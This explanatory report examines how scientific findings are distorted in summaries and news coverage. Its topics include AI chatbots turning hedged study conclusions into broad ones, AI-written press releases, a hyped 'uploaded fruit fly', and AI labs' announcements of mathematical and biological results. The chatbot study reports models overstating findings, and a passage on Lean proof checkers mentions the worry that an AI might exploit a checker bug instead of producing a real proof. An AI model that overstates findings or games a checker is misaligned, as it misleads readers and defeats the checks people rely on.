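Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models given that instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether it backfired, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction didn't specify what to preserve. Someone could write "reduces" instead of "reduced" without considering it inaccurate. An instruction to keep the past tense and specify who was studied might work better, but the researchers didn't try one.

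Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an AI's choice of words, did make a difference. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many people who use a chatbot through its website can't change the temperature.

The researchers also compared AI and human summaries of the 100 full medical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors, and were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones. This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and no Claude model. The study doesn't show that chatbots exaggerate more than the news does, because press officers and reporters might have done worse than specialists writing for doctors.

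Even so, Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) opened by reporting that AI tools overhype findings "far more often than humans". It also reported that broad conclusions were 39 times as likely in LLaMA 3.3's summaries as in the original abstracts. The reporter copied "39 times" correctly from the paper, but it is an odds ratio, so it gave readers a greatly inflated figure. In the table above, the share rose from 20% to 89%, which makes broad conclusions about four and a half times as common.

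The newest models in the study date from March 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed, so none of these percentages describes a current chatbot. It would be risky to assume that the problem has since disappeared or grown. Newer models were often worse within the study, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, and models of a similar age differed greatly. In 2026, Belem and colleagues found that chatbots changed the certainty of findings more often than journalists did. That suggests the problem outlasted the 2025 study, though changing how certain a finding sounds is different from changing how broadly it applies.

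### How much do machines write?

The AI that summarises a press release may be working from text that another AI wrote. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, published in *Patterns* in October 2025, estimates the AI share of 537,413 corporate press releases. The method finds the mixture of known human writing and known AI writing that best fits a large collection of text. It does not try to identify individual AI-written releases.

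On Newswire, the estimate was 23.8% of sentences in September 2024, compared with 16.5% on PRNewswire, which generally serves larger companies. Data for the third service, PRWeb, ended in January 2024, when the estimate was around 15%. Releases about science and technology had the highest share on both PRNewswire and PRWeb in late 2023, at 16.8%.

The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text they had made, and it slightly overestimated AI's share. When AI had written 20% of a Newswire mixture, the estimate was 22.6%. Correcting for this would lower the Newswire figure from 23.8% to about 21%. But the method can miss AI text that a person has edited heavily or that closely resembles human writing, so the researchers consider their estimates a lower bound. The levelling off in 2024 may mean that companies stopped adopting AI for this work, or only that AI writing became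 harder to detect.

The announcement of this study claimed more than the study estimated. The journal's publisher, Cell Press, titled its release "AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024". The estimate was a share of sentences, but the headline presents it as a share of releases. If AI had written a quarter of the sentences in every release, it would have contributed to all of them but written none in full. The headline also extends Newswire's figure to corporate releases in general, and "wrote" does not cover the sentences that AI had only modified. The research news site Scimex reposted the release as *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, which makes the same change from sentences to releases but adds "probably".

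The release also says AI use "overall" rose from 1.5% to more than 15% by August 2023, but in the preprint those figures are for consumer complaints to an American financial regulator. The study's introduction may have contributed to this, because it gives "around 24%" for company press releases without mentioning that the figure comes from one service.

More than 9% of news in American newspapers contains at least some AI text, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. The share was 16.1% for science and technology and 11.7% for health, Press Gazette reports. It was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 95% of the authors had not disclosed using AI, according to MediaPost.

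### AI at both ends

None of these studies followed a finding through an AI-written release, an AI-written article and a chatbot's summary, so we can only infer what happens along that route. The studies of press releases and newspapers measured who wrote the text, not whether it was accurate, and AI text can be accurate. A press officer who asks a chatbot for a draft and corrects it carefully may produce a better release than one who writes it in a hurry.

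Small changes could add up over several rewrites. Suppose that each AI rewrite broadens 20% of the claims that still have their proper limits, and that none restores a limit. After three rewrites, 49% of the claims would be too broad. The 20% is an illustration, and the true figure would depend on the models and on how carefully people edited the text. If the rewrites drop the fact that a result came from 54 people or from mice, a chatbot that sees only the third version can't tell readers about it.

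Chatbots could also shorten the chain. Few newspaper readers would look up a medical paper and work through it, but a chatbot can read one in seconds and explain it in ordinary language. In Horta Ribeiro's experiment, people who worked directly from the abstract preserved the conclusion better than people at the end of a chain. If the same is true of AI, a chatbot that reads the paper may give a more faithful account than a news story several rewrites away from it. A chatbot that reads only the news coverage will probably repeat its errors, and the user may not notice which source it used.

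## How are brain research milestones distorted?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly to a computer. It had actually connected a simplified model of a fly's brain to a virtual body that came with its own walking program. The company's leaders started the exaggeration, and news sites added to it. In older newspaper coverage of the brain, much of the distortion came from the choice of studies. Reporters covered striking first results but rarely the later work that contradicted them.

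### Brain research in the newspapers

O'Connor, Rees and Joffe of University College London analysed 2,931 articles about the brain that six British national newspapers published between 2000 and 2010. Columbia Journalism Review reports the main figures from their 2012 paper, *Neuroscience in the Public Sphere*. The largest group, 43%, discussed ways to improve the brain or threats to it, while 36% covered mental disorders and 24% covered basic brain functions. An article could count under more than one topic.

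Researchers found that newspapers often used brain research to support points about other subjects. Scientific American's *Neuroscience Coverage* gives examples. In 2005 the Daily Mail told readers that regular crosswords and sudoku could make their brains appear up to 14 years younger. In 2001 the Daily Telegraph reported a study that found multitasking inefficient by announcing that "Superwoman has been rumbled", as if the experiment had settled whether women could combine a career with a social life. Other articles described gay people, criminals or obese people as having distinctive types of brain.

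O'Connor and her colleagues had too many articles to check each one against the research behind it, so their percentages show what newspapers wrote about, not how often the coverage was wrong. *Media Reporting of Neuroscience Depends on Timing, Topic and Newspaper Type*, an analysis of 1,080 British and Dutch articles, found that only 13% discussed both the benefits and the limitations of the research. But 57% were neutral in tone, and a neutral article can be accurate.

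In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) examined what happened to brain findings after newspapers covered them. They identified 47 studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the 1990s that newspapers had reported within days of publication. For the ten with the most coverage, they searched for related research up to 2011 and counted the newspaper articles about that research too.

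"Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to Be False", published in PLoS ONE in 2012, examined the ten ADHD studies from the 1990s that newspapers covered most. Seven of the ten were the first studies of their question. Later research refuted or greatly weakened the conclusions of six of those, and the seventh had been neither confirmed nor refuted. Of the other three, two were confirmed and one was weakened. Newspapers ran 223 articles about the ten studies, but only 57 about 67 related studies.

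| Finding in the widely covered study | Newspaper articles | What related studies found | Newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with ADHD had 70% more of a protein that carries dopamine (1999) | 37 | No clear difference | 3 |
| A gene variant was present in 49% of children with ADHD and 21% of others (1996) | 19 | 23% and 17% | 0 |
| Adults with ADHD used 8.1% less glucose in the brain (1990) | 18 | Not confirmed by the same group in four more studies | 0 |
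| Sugar and aspartame did not affect children's behaviour (1994) | 24 | The same | 21 |

The dopamine study compared six adults with ADHD with 30 others, and the Boston Globe reported that brain scans were "seen as test in attention disorder". Eleven later studies did not support the finding. Newspaper readers would have had little chance of learning this, because only one of the 57 articles on related studies mentioned that an earlier, widely covered finding was now in doubt.

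The distortion comes from which studies newspapers chose to cover. Reporters may have described each study correctly, so comparing their stories with the papers, as the Cardiff team did for health news, might reveal nothing wrong. But newspapers favoured prestigious journals, which tend to publish new and surprising results, and such results are more likely than most to be wrong. Newspapers do cover negative findings, though, and they gave plenty of coverage to the sugar study and the research that agreed with it. The analysis covers only one disorder, and Gonon's team made its own judgment about which findings had held up, but the later evidence is clear for most of the ten studies.

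Some ADHD papers also misled reporters directly. In *Misrepresentation of Neuroscience Data Might Give Rise to Misleading Conclusions*, Gonon, Bezard and Boraud (2011) identified two papers whose conclusions did not match their results. Of 61 media articles about them, only one described the results adequately.

### How the virtual fly works

Eon built its fly from parts that other researchers had already published. It began with the FlyWire connectome. A connectome is a map of neurons and the connections between them. This one covers the brain of an adult fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Nobody had scanned the rest of that fly, so the map doesn't show how its brain connected to its muscles.

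*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turns a static map of connections between neurons into a working model by applying the same simple "leaky integrate-and-fire" rules to every neuron. Each neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. When one neuron fires, it pushes the voltage of the neurons it connects to up or down, depending on which chemical messenger it probably uses. The push is stronger if more synapses, or points of contact, join the two cells. The voltage then leaks back towards −52. If enough pushes arrive close together to raise it to −45, the neuron fires too and its voltage resets.

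The leak follows one equation, dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T, where v is the voltage, v₀ is the resting voltage, g is the input from other neurons and T is 20 milliseconds. With no input, the neuron loses most of any extra voltage within a few hundredths of a second.

The model leaves out a great deal, including the shapes of neurons, hunger and other internal states, and all learning. Every neuron is silent until the researchers stimulate something. But the model works surprisingly well for simple responses. When Shiu's team stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons at a fixed rate, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 simulation out of 100, so the fly's actual wiring evidently matters to the result.

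A team in Lausanne developed the virtual body, NeuroMechFly. It has 87 joints and runs in software that simulates forces and contact with the ground. Its controllers are programs that researchers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. A walking controller calculates where each of the six legs should go.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company joined brain and body in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

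1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The activity spreads through the model's connections.
3. The software reads a handful of neurons that carry signals out of the brain and converts their activity into simple commands, such as "turn", "go faster" or "groom".
4. The controllers carry out the command, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

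A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from its brain to its body. Eon used only a few, and its staff set by hand how strongly each one affected movement. The company compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict what a car will do without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, and it implies that the brain model did not produce the walk. In a living fly, neurons in the nerve cord do much of the leg coordination, and Eon did not simulate them.

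The video showed a glowing brain next to the fly. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the lights came from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which other researchers had trained to detect motion. Eon fed that model's output into the brain model, but acknowledged that the visual activity was "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behavior. Many viewers must have assumed they were watching the fly's brain move its legs.

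### From a brain model to "Humans are next"

Shiu and colleagues make some large claims in their paper, such as that their model can describe "entire sensorimotor transformations", from a taste to a movement of the mouth. They qualify this with "at least at a coarse level" and list what the model omits. The word "upload" does not come from the paper. By 2026 Shiu was working at Eon, and two of the company's leaders described his model in much grander terms.

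Alexander Wissner-Gross, a cofounder, released the video in early March. He called it the first "embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors" and wrote that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain" that was "making a body move". By Carboncopies' definition, an emulation reproduces all the relevant behaviour of a system by recreating what happens inside it. On 8 March the chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), posted *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* on X and described the result as "in our view, a real uploaded animal".

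Andregg acknowledged that Eon could not trace the fly's motor neurons and that the fly could not form long-term memories. But he also wrote that the fly worked with "only 4 things": the connections, their strengths, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and the simple neuron model. He left out the trained controllers, without which the fly would not have walked. He concluded that the result showed how much information the brain's architecture captures. Two days later, Eon cautioned in its technical account that the work was not yet proof that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

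On the day the technical account came out, the news site Al Bawaba published *'Humans are next': Scientists upload a fruit fly's brain into a computer* (2026). Nobody in the article says "Humans are next". The closest statement is from Wissner-Gross, who said Eon was expanding "to attempt the mouse and human brains next". The headline leaves out the mouse and the word "attempt", and its quotation marks suggest that a scientist said the words, as the quotation marks around "spurs rioting" did in the GABA story.

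Al Bawaba also reversed one of Wissner-Gross's statements. He had insisted that the fly was "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", meaning a program that had learned by trial and error to act like a fly, but Al Bawaba reported that it was. The mistaken version happened to be closer to the truth about the legs, because researchers had trained their controllers to imitate flies.

Other writers expressed doubt but still repeated the claims. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) said that the work was unpublished, but also that "this is not a simulation", although Wissner-Gross had described the brain as "running in simulation". Elon Musk replied "wow" to the clip, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called the fly "a living being…online".

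The claim to be first was also weaker than it sounded. A month earlier, in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had described a controller with the structure of the whole fly connectome. They trained it to move a simulated fly's body, whereas Eon's brain model ran without training, so Wissner-Gross could argue that his narrower claim was still true. Al Bawaba's broader claim, that nobody had ever combined a simulated brain with a functioning body, was false because another team had done this for a worm in 2024.

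### Where did 91% come from?

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Neither his post nor Eon's technical account explains how it was measured. The figure probably comes from the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions against experiments and found that 91% were right. Many of the predictions were about particular neurons, such as whether a neuron would respond to sugar or whether a fly would feed less without that neuron. The model had no body at the time, so the tests did not measure how well a virtual fly behaved.

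Wissner-Gross used a different figure, writing that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" in a passage of his post that survives in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. That figure matches one experiment in the same paper. Shiu's team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the flies extended part of their mouthparts. The model had predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

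This result is good but less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the 106 types made the flies extend their mouthparts. A model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%. The connectome model's achievement was finding 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and reported that accuracy fell from 91% to 84% without this experiment.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | What was supposedly accurate |
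|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | 91% | 164 predictions about neurons and simple responses |
| Wissner-Gross | 95% | The brain model's predictions of "motor behavior" |
| Andregg | 91% | The uploaded fly's behaviour |
| Futurism | 95% | Predictions of the simulated fly's movements |
| Gizmodo | 95% | An AI algorithm's match with the firing of real neurons |
| Nexithon Technologies | 91% | A simulated body's walking and grooming |

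The last three rows come from Tangermann's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* in Futurism; Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* in Gizmodo; and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (December 2026). Wright was otherwise sceptical and called Eon's plan to upload minds "dubious", but he repeated a number that had lost its meaning and added a mention of an AI algorithm that isn't in Eon's technical account.

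Nexithon repeated the 91% figure nine months after the announcement, long after experts had questioned it. Yet its writer kept Andregg's caveat that the fly "cannot remember anything" and presented it as the most interesting part of the story. The less dramatic caveat about the missing motor neurons does not appear in the article's summary, which describes 139,255 neurons driving the body.

### The corrections and Eon's defence

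Critics responded within about a week. The Verge interviewed neuroscientists and philosophers for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said the claim of a "real uploaded animal" was not credible and that Eon should test the fly's behaviour against real data. He added, "Also, the fly does not fly." Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal thought the technical account was useful but late, and still not detailed enough for other scientists to check the work.

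Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, pointed out that if a virtual body already has programs for walking and grooming, almost any signal that starts the right program will look like fly behaviour. The video also presented dust, a trail to follow and food one at a time, so a viewer could not tell whether the brain model was choosing between actions. Carboncopies worried that the field would lose credibility "for a single company's investment round".

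Some of the criticism also went too far. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that the group had the connections between cells but not details such as neurotransmitters or the strength of the connections. The model does include estimates of both. Software predicted the neurotransmitters, and the number of synapses stands in for strength. Carboncopies called the walking and grooming "hard-coded", but researchers had trained the walking controllers, and the brain model could steer the fly and change its speed as well as start a movement. Someone who read only the corrections might not learn that the brain model had itself passed serious tests in 2024.

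Andregg stood by his announcement. He told The Verge that he saw uploading as having different levels rather than being "a binary concept". He called the fly a "minimum viable product", the start-up term for a first version good enough to release, and said he and his collaborators thought it was "conscious in a limited sense". He conceded that it wasn't a perfect replica and pointed out that Eon had never said it was.

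Eon never claimed perfection, and its first thread mentioned the missing parts further down. But most people understand an upload as a complete copy, as when they upload a photo. Andregg's defence makes the statement harder to refute by making it mean much less. If an upload can have levels, and a rough model with a few behaviours reaches the lowest, then the 2024 brain model was arguably a partial upload before Eon worked on it.

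Shiu, the scientist behind the brain model, was more careful than the company's executives. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, he agreed that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". He also said the company had partly wanted to show that the work was exciting and no longer science fiction. The company's technical account was also more measured than its announcement. The strong language about the fly came with the publicity, whereas in the fractions study much of it was already in the paper.

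### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington responded in *The digital sphinx* by making a virtual fly walk using a worm's connectome.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and no legs. The team built a model of its nervous system and connected it to a simulated fly body. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors on the body to the model's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal about a leg joint might reach a neuron that normally detects a chemical. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the model's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only this network, not the worm model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

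A model of a worm's nervous system, connected to a fly's body through a trained network, made the body walk very realistically. Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless", because worms move by wriggling and the fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons of any kind. The trained network had learned to turn whatever the worm's neurons did into steps. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a brain model resembles a brain, at least when a flexible program connects the model to the body.

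The experiment does not show that Eon's brain model contributed nothing, because Eon describes a different set-up. Eon says its staff chose by hand how a few brain signals would influence existing controllers, rather than training a new network to interpret the whole brain. The Transmitter's report contradicts this account, saying that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the pieces. Both systems do share a weakness, because the part that produces realistic steps lies outside the connectome.

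Eon could test how much the brain model matters by shuffling the model's connections and checking whether the fly still stopped to groom and found its food. When Shiu's team shuffled the connections in the brain model without a body, the response to sugar almost disappeared. Eon has not reported the same test with the body attached. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body in this way. He may well be right about walking, but it is less obvious that a random network would make the fly groom when dust landed on it.

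Brunton and colleagues had not run that control either. They write that a random network would do as well as the worm's connectome, and reviewers for the journal eLife, whose comments appear with *The digital sphinx*, asked them to test this claim. One reviewer supported the challenge to Eon but warned the team against "a similar trap of non-rigorous sensationalism". Two others pointed out that a worm's wriggling and a fly's walking are both rhythmic. The worm's wiring might therefore have supplied something useful, and the model might not be quite as meaningless as the team believes. eLife's editors nevertheless judged the evidence for the basic warning "solid".

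Even the warning became a more appealing story as it circulated. The Transmitter's picture caption said that a worm's brain "can control a fruit fly body", which is the impression the experiment should have dispelled. The researchers' own video caption is similar.

### The next fly

In September 2026 researchers released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord missing from Eon's model. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, by the Google researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026), credited the Janelia Research Campus, Google and partners. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* mentions only Google in its headline, and adds that software engineers "immediately make it run Doom", a 1993 video game.

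The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. He wrote that Janelia had produced the connectome with some computing support from Google. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. In one, a fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator had trained the system on a single song, and the system made little use of visual input. Mineault felt he had to repeat that "we have not uploaded flies", but he also thought the stunts were fun and got people interested in a real scientific resource.

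### Three earlier announcements

In November 2009 IBM announced that it had simulated a cortex, the brain's outer layer, on a scale larger than a cat's. The comparison was already in the researchers' paper, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, which reported simulations with up to 1.6 billion neurons and about 9 trillion synapses. Those numbers supported the claim about scale, but the paper showed only that a supercomputer could run a network of that size, not that the network worked like a cat's brain. Headlines about a simulated cat brain lost this distinction. Henry Markram, who later led the Human Brain Project, called IBM's claim a hoax, which was unfair, because the simulation was a real feat of computing.

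The scientists who got neurons to play Pong chose the disputed word "sentience" themselves. In 2022, Brett Kagan and his colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* in the journal Neuron. They had grown human and mouse neurons on a chip, used electrical signals to indicate the ball's position, and found that rallies became longer with practice. The paper defines sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require feeling. Most readers would take "sentient" to mean that the cells could feel, so a reporter who repeated the word from the title accurately still misled the public. Other researchers objected in the same journal the following year, and Carboncopies still cites "Sentient Pong" as a warning.

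The mouse simulation of November 2025 needed less correction. The Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, modeling each neuron in much more detail than Eon did. Their paper describes a "whole cortex", but the institute's publicity also called it a virtual brain. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, according to Wright, so the simulation covered roughly an eighth of them. A story about a "virtual mouse brain" would overstate the result, but readers could find the correction in the paper's title. There was no paper for readers to check about Eon's fly.

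## How are AI laboratories' announcements distorted?

AI laboratories often announce results before anyone outside has checked them, so the first news stories report results that may be wrong. In 2025 OpenAI staff presented a literature search as new mathematics, and in 2026 biologists disputed what Anthropic called its AI agents' first discovery. But when an Anthropic mathematician announced a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some outlets still called it a "claim" after several programs had checked every step.

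### Publishing first, checking later

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI posted six mathematics papers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and listed itself as the sole author. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the release in its own files as raw research output and gave its review status as "unchecked". OpenAI also publishes in bulk. In October, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, carried the headline "Deluge of 377 OpenAI proofs bewilders the math world". Referees often take months to review a single mathematics paper.

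Staff also post about results themselves, and it can be hard to tell whether they are speaking for the company. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a four-page note on his personal website after asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his "ability to announce". Anthropic did not answer the agency's request for comment.

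The uncertainty lasts longer in some subjects than in others. A specialist can recognise an old result within hours, and a computer can check a suitably written proof within a day, but a laboratory may need months or years to find out what a stretch of DNA does.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. Bloom marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, so a few of the open problems have solutions in papers he hasn't seen.

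In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted on X that he and a colleague had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Finding a solution can mean looking it up or working it out. Sellke's wording allows either meaning, but Weil's can only mean that GPT-5 worked the solutions out.

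Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted the post, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had also celebrated the result, acknowledged that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature. Bubeck added that this was still valuable because searching the literature is hard. He had a point, since old papers often describe a problem in different terms, and Bloom could now correct ten entries. But Weil had presented a useful literature search as new mathematics before any journalist was involved.

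AI did soon solve one such problem. In January 2026 Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, judged that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously". The proof came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic. Tao noted that the literature already contained similar results obtained by similar methods.

Even short descriptions of real successes can mislead. A timeline on the website of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, records that Erdős problem 707 was "resolved with a vibe-coded Lean proof" in October 2025. "Vibe-coded" means that a chatbot wrote the code. The mathematicians Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon had found the answer, a counterexample, themselves, and the chatbot translated the argument into Lean. Alexeev and Mixon also learned that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample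 in 1947, before Erdős posed the problem.

### Did Claude's agents make a discovery?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory, where AI agents read about hard problems and suggest ideas for human scientists to test. It said the laboratory had made its first discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that a system of 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern before and called it "reminiscent" of what led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

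By 8 October the comparison had become stronger. Anthropic had compared the pattern with an early clue to CRISPR, but the headline of Hunt (2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, calls the discovery itself "CRISPR-like". Many readers will know CRISPR only as the gene-editing tool, so they may think Claude found something similar.

Lucas Harrington, a biologist, objected to the word "discovery" in a widely shared post that Eli Lilly's chief executive supported. He argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The history of CRISPR partly supports his argument. Japanese researchers reported the first repeats in 1987, experiments showed in 2007 that they were part of a bacterial immune system, and the gene-editing method followed in 2012. But Harrington's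 standard would exclude a good deal of human work, including the 1987 observation, which biologists generally count as a discovery even though nobody knew then what the repeats were for.

The dispute over novelty is more serious. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already discovered this pattern. He regularly discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied it, and Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway. Both sides could be right about who found what. If Mestre's team had not yet published the pattern, it could have been missing from every catalogue, and Anthropic would have been the first to announce something his team had already found.

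The MIT Technology Review article calls the agents' contribution laboratory grunt work, not a discovery. It also accepts that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate science, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. The article blames the companies for insisting that their systems make discoveries themselves, when they could present them as tools, like microscopes. People then argue about whether the result was a breakthrough or a failure, and overlook that it was ordinary but useful. The criticism of the announcement is fair, though "grunt work" probably understates a search that ended with a pattern two groups of scientists considered worth claiming.

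### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians use the zeta function, ζ(s), to study how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero is a complex number whose real part is 1/2, a conjecture now called the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge's note of 20 November 2026 was cautious for such a large result. He wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean.

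Anthropic announced the proof the day after its first public sale of shares, which raised $81 billion, and the timing invited suspicion. But the company could have announced the proof before the sale if it had wanted to use it to sell the shares, because Alpöge had found it the previous Sunday, according to the Associated Press.

News reports quickly changed who got credit for the work. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), leaves out that Alpöge, a number theorist, had worked on the proof with Claude for months. The headline has some basis, because Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The title shown in a browser tab, "Claude chatbot claims Riemann Hypothesis proof", presents the chatbot as announcing the proof. A summary on the same page is closer to the original and credits Claude with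 helping.

### How do you check 17 million lines in a day?

Mathematicians could find out whether the proof was valid without reading it. A Lean proof breaks an argument into very small steps, and a program called a kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. This check doesn't require an understanding of why the argument works, and it is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

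Someone still has to make sure that the proof establishes the right statement. If the file defined the Riemann hypothesis wrongly, the kernel could accept a flawless proof of something else. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics list four requirements:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had already vetted the version in the library.
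- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools confirmed it.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Independent proof checkers matter because a proof assistant's kernel can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who wrote the checker con-leche, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had never seen an AI agent try this without being asked. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it cannot accept a false proof.

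Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the times of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement, and an independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof at 19:05. Another checker, con-leche, accepted it that evening in just over three minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an extra assumption. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct at 13:55 UTC the next day.

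### Still a "claim"

"Claims" was a reasonable word in the first hours. When The Straits Times published its story at 20:00 UTC, its photo caption said nobody had independently verified the proof. Nanoda had accepted the proof an hour earlier, but a reporter could hardly have known that, and Sutherland's checks were still running. The word became misleading as the checks finished.

The table lists three later descriptions beside the checks: Voss (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude*; Moon (2026), *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, on Engadget; and Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

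| Time (UTC) | Check or description |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 19:05 | Nanoda accepts the whole proof |
| 20 November, 21:19 | Con-leche confirms that it proves the right statement |
| 21 November, 06:06 | Voss: "No verification yet" |
| 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |
| 21 November, 19:45 | Moon: "claims to have proven" |
| 23 November, 05:05 | Maier: "A Claimed Proof" |

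Voss's article also states that there had been no independent confirmation, which was wrong by then. Moon's headline is literally true, because Alpöge did claim to have a proof. But Maier points out that people claim proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. A reader who knows this will see "claims" and assume that the new proof is probably wrong too. The Guardian, however, reported the same day that "Experts say the claim checks out", a line quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

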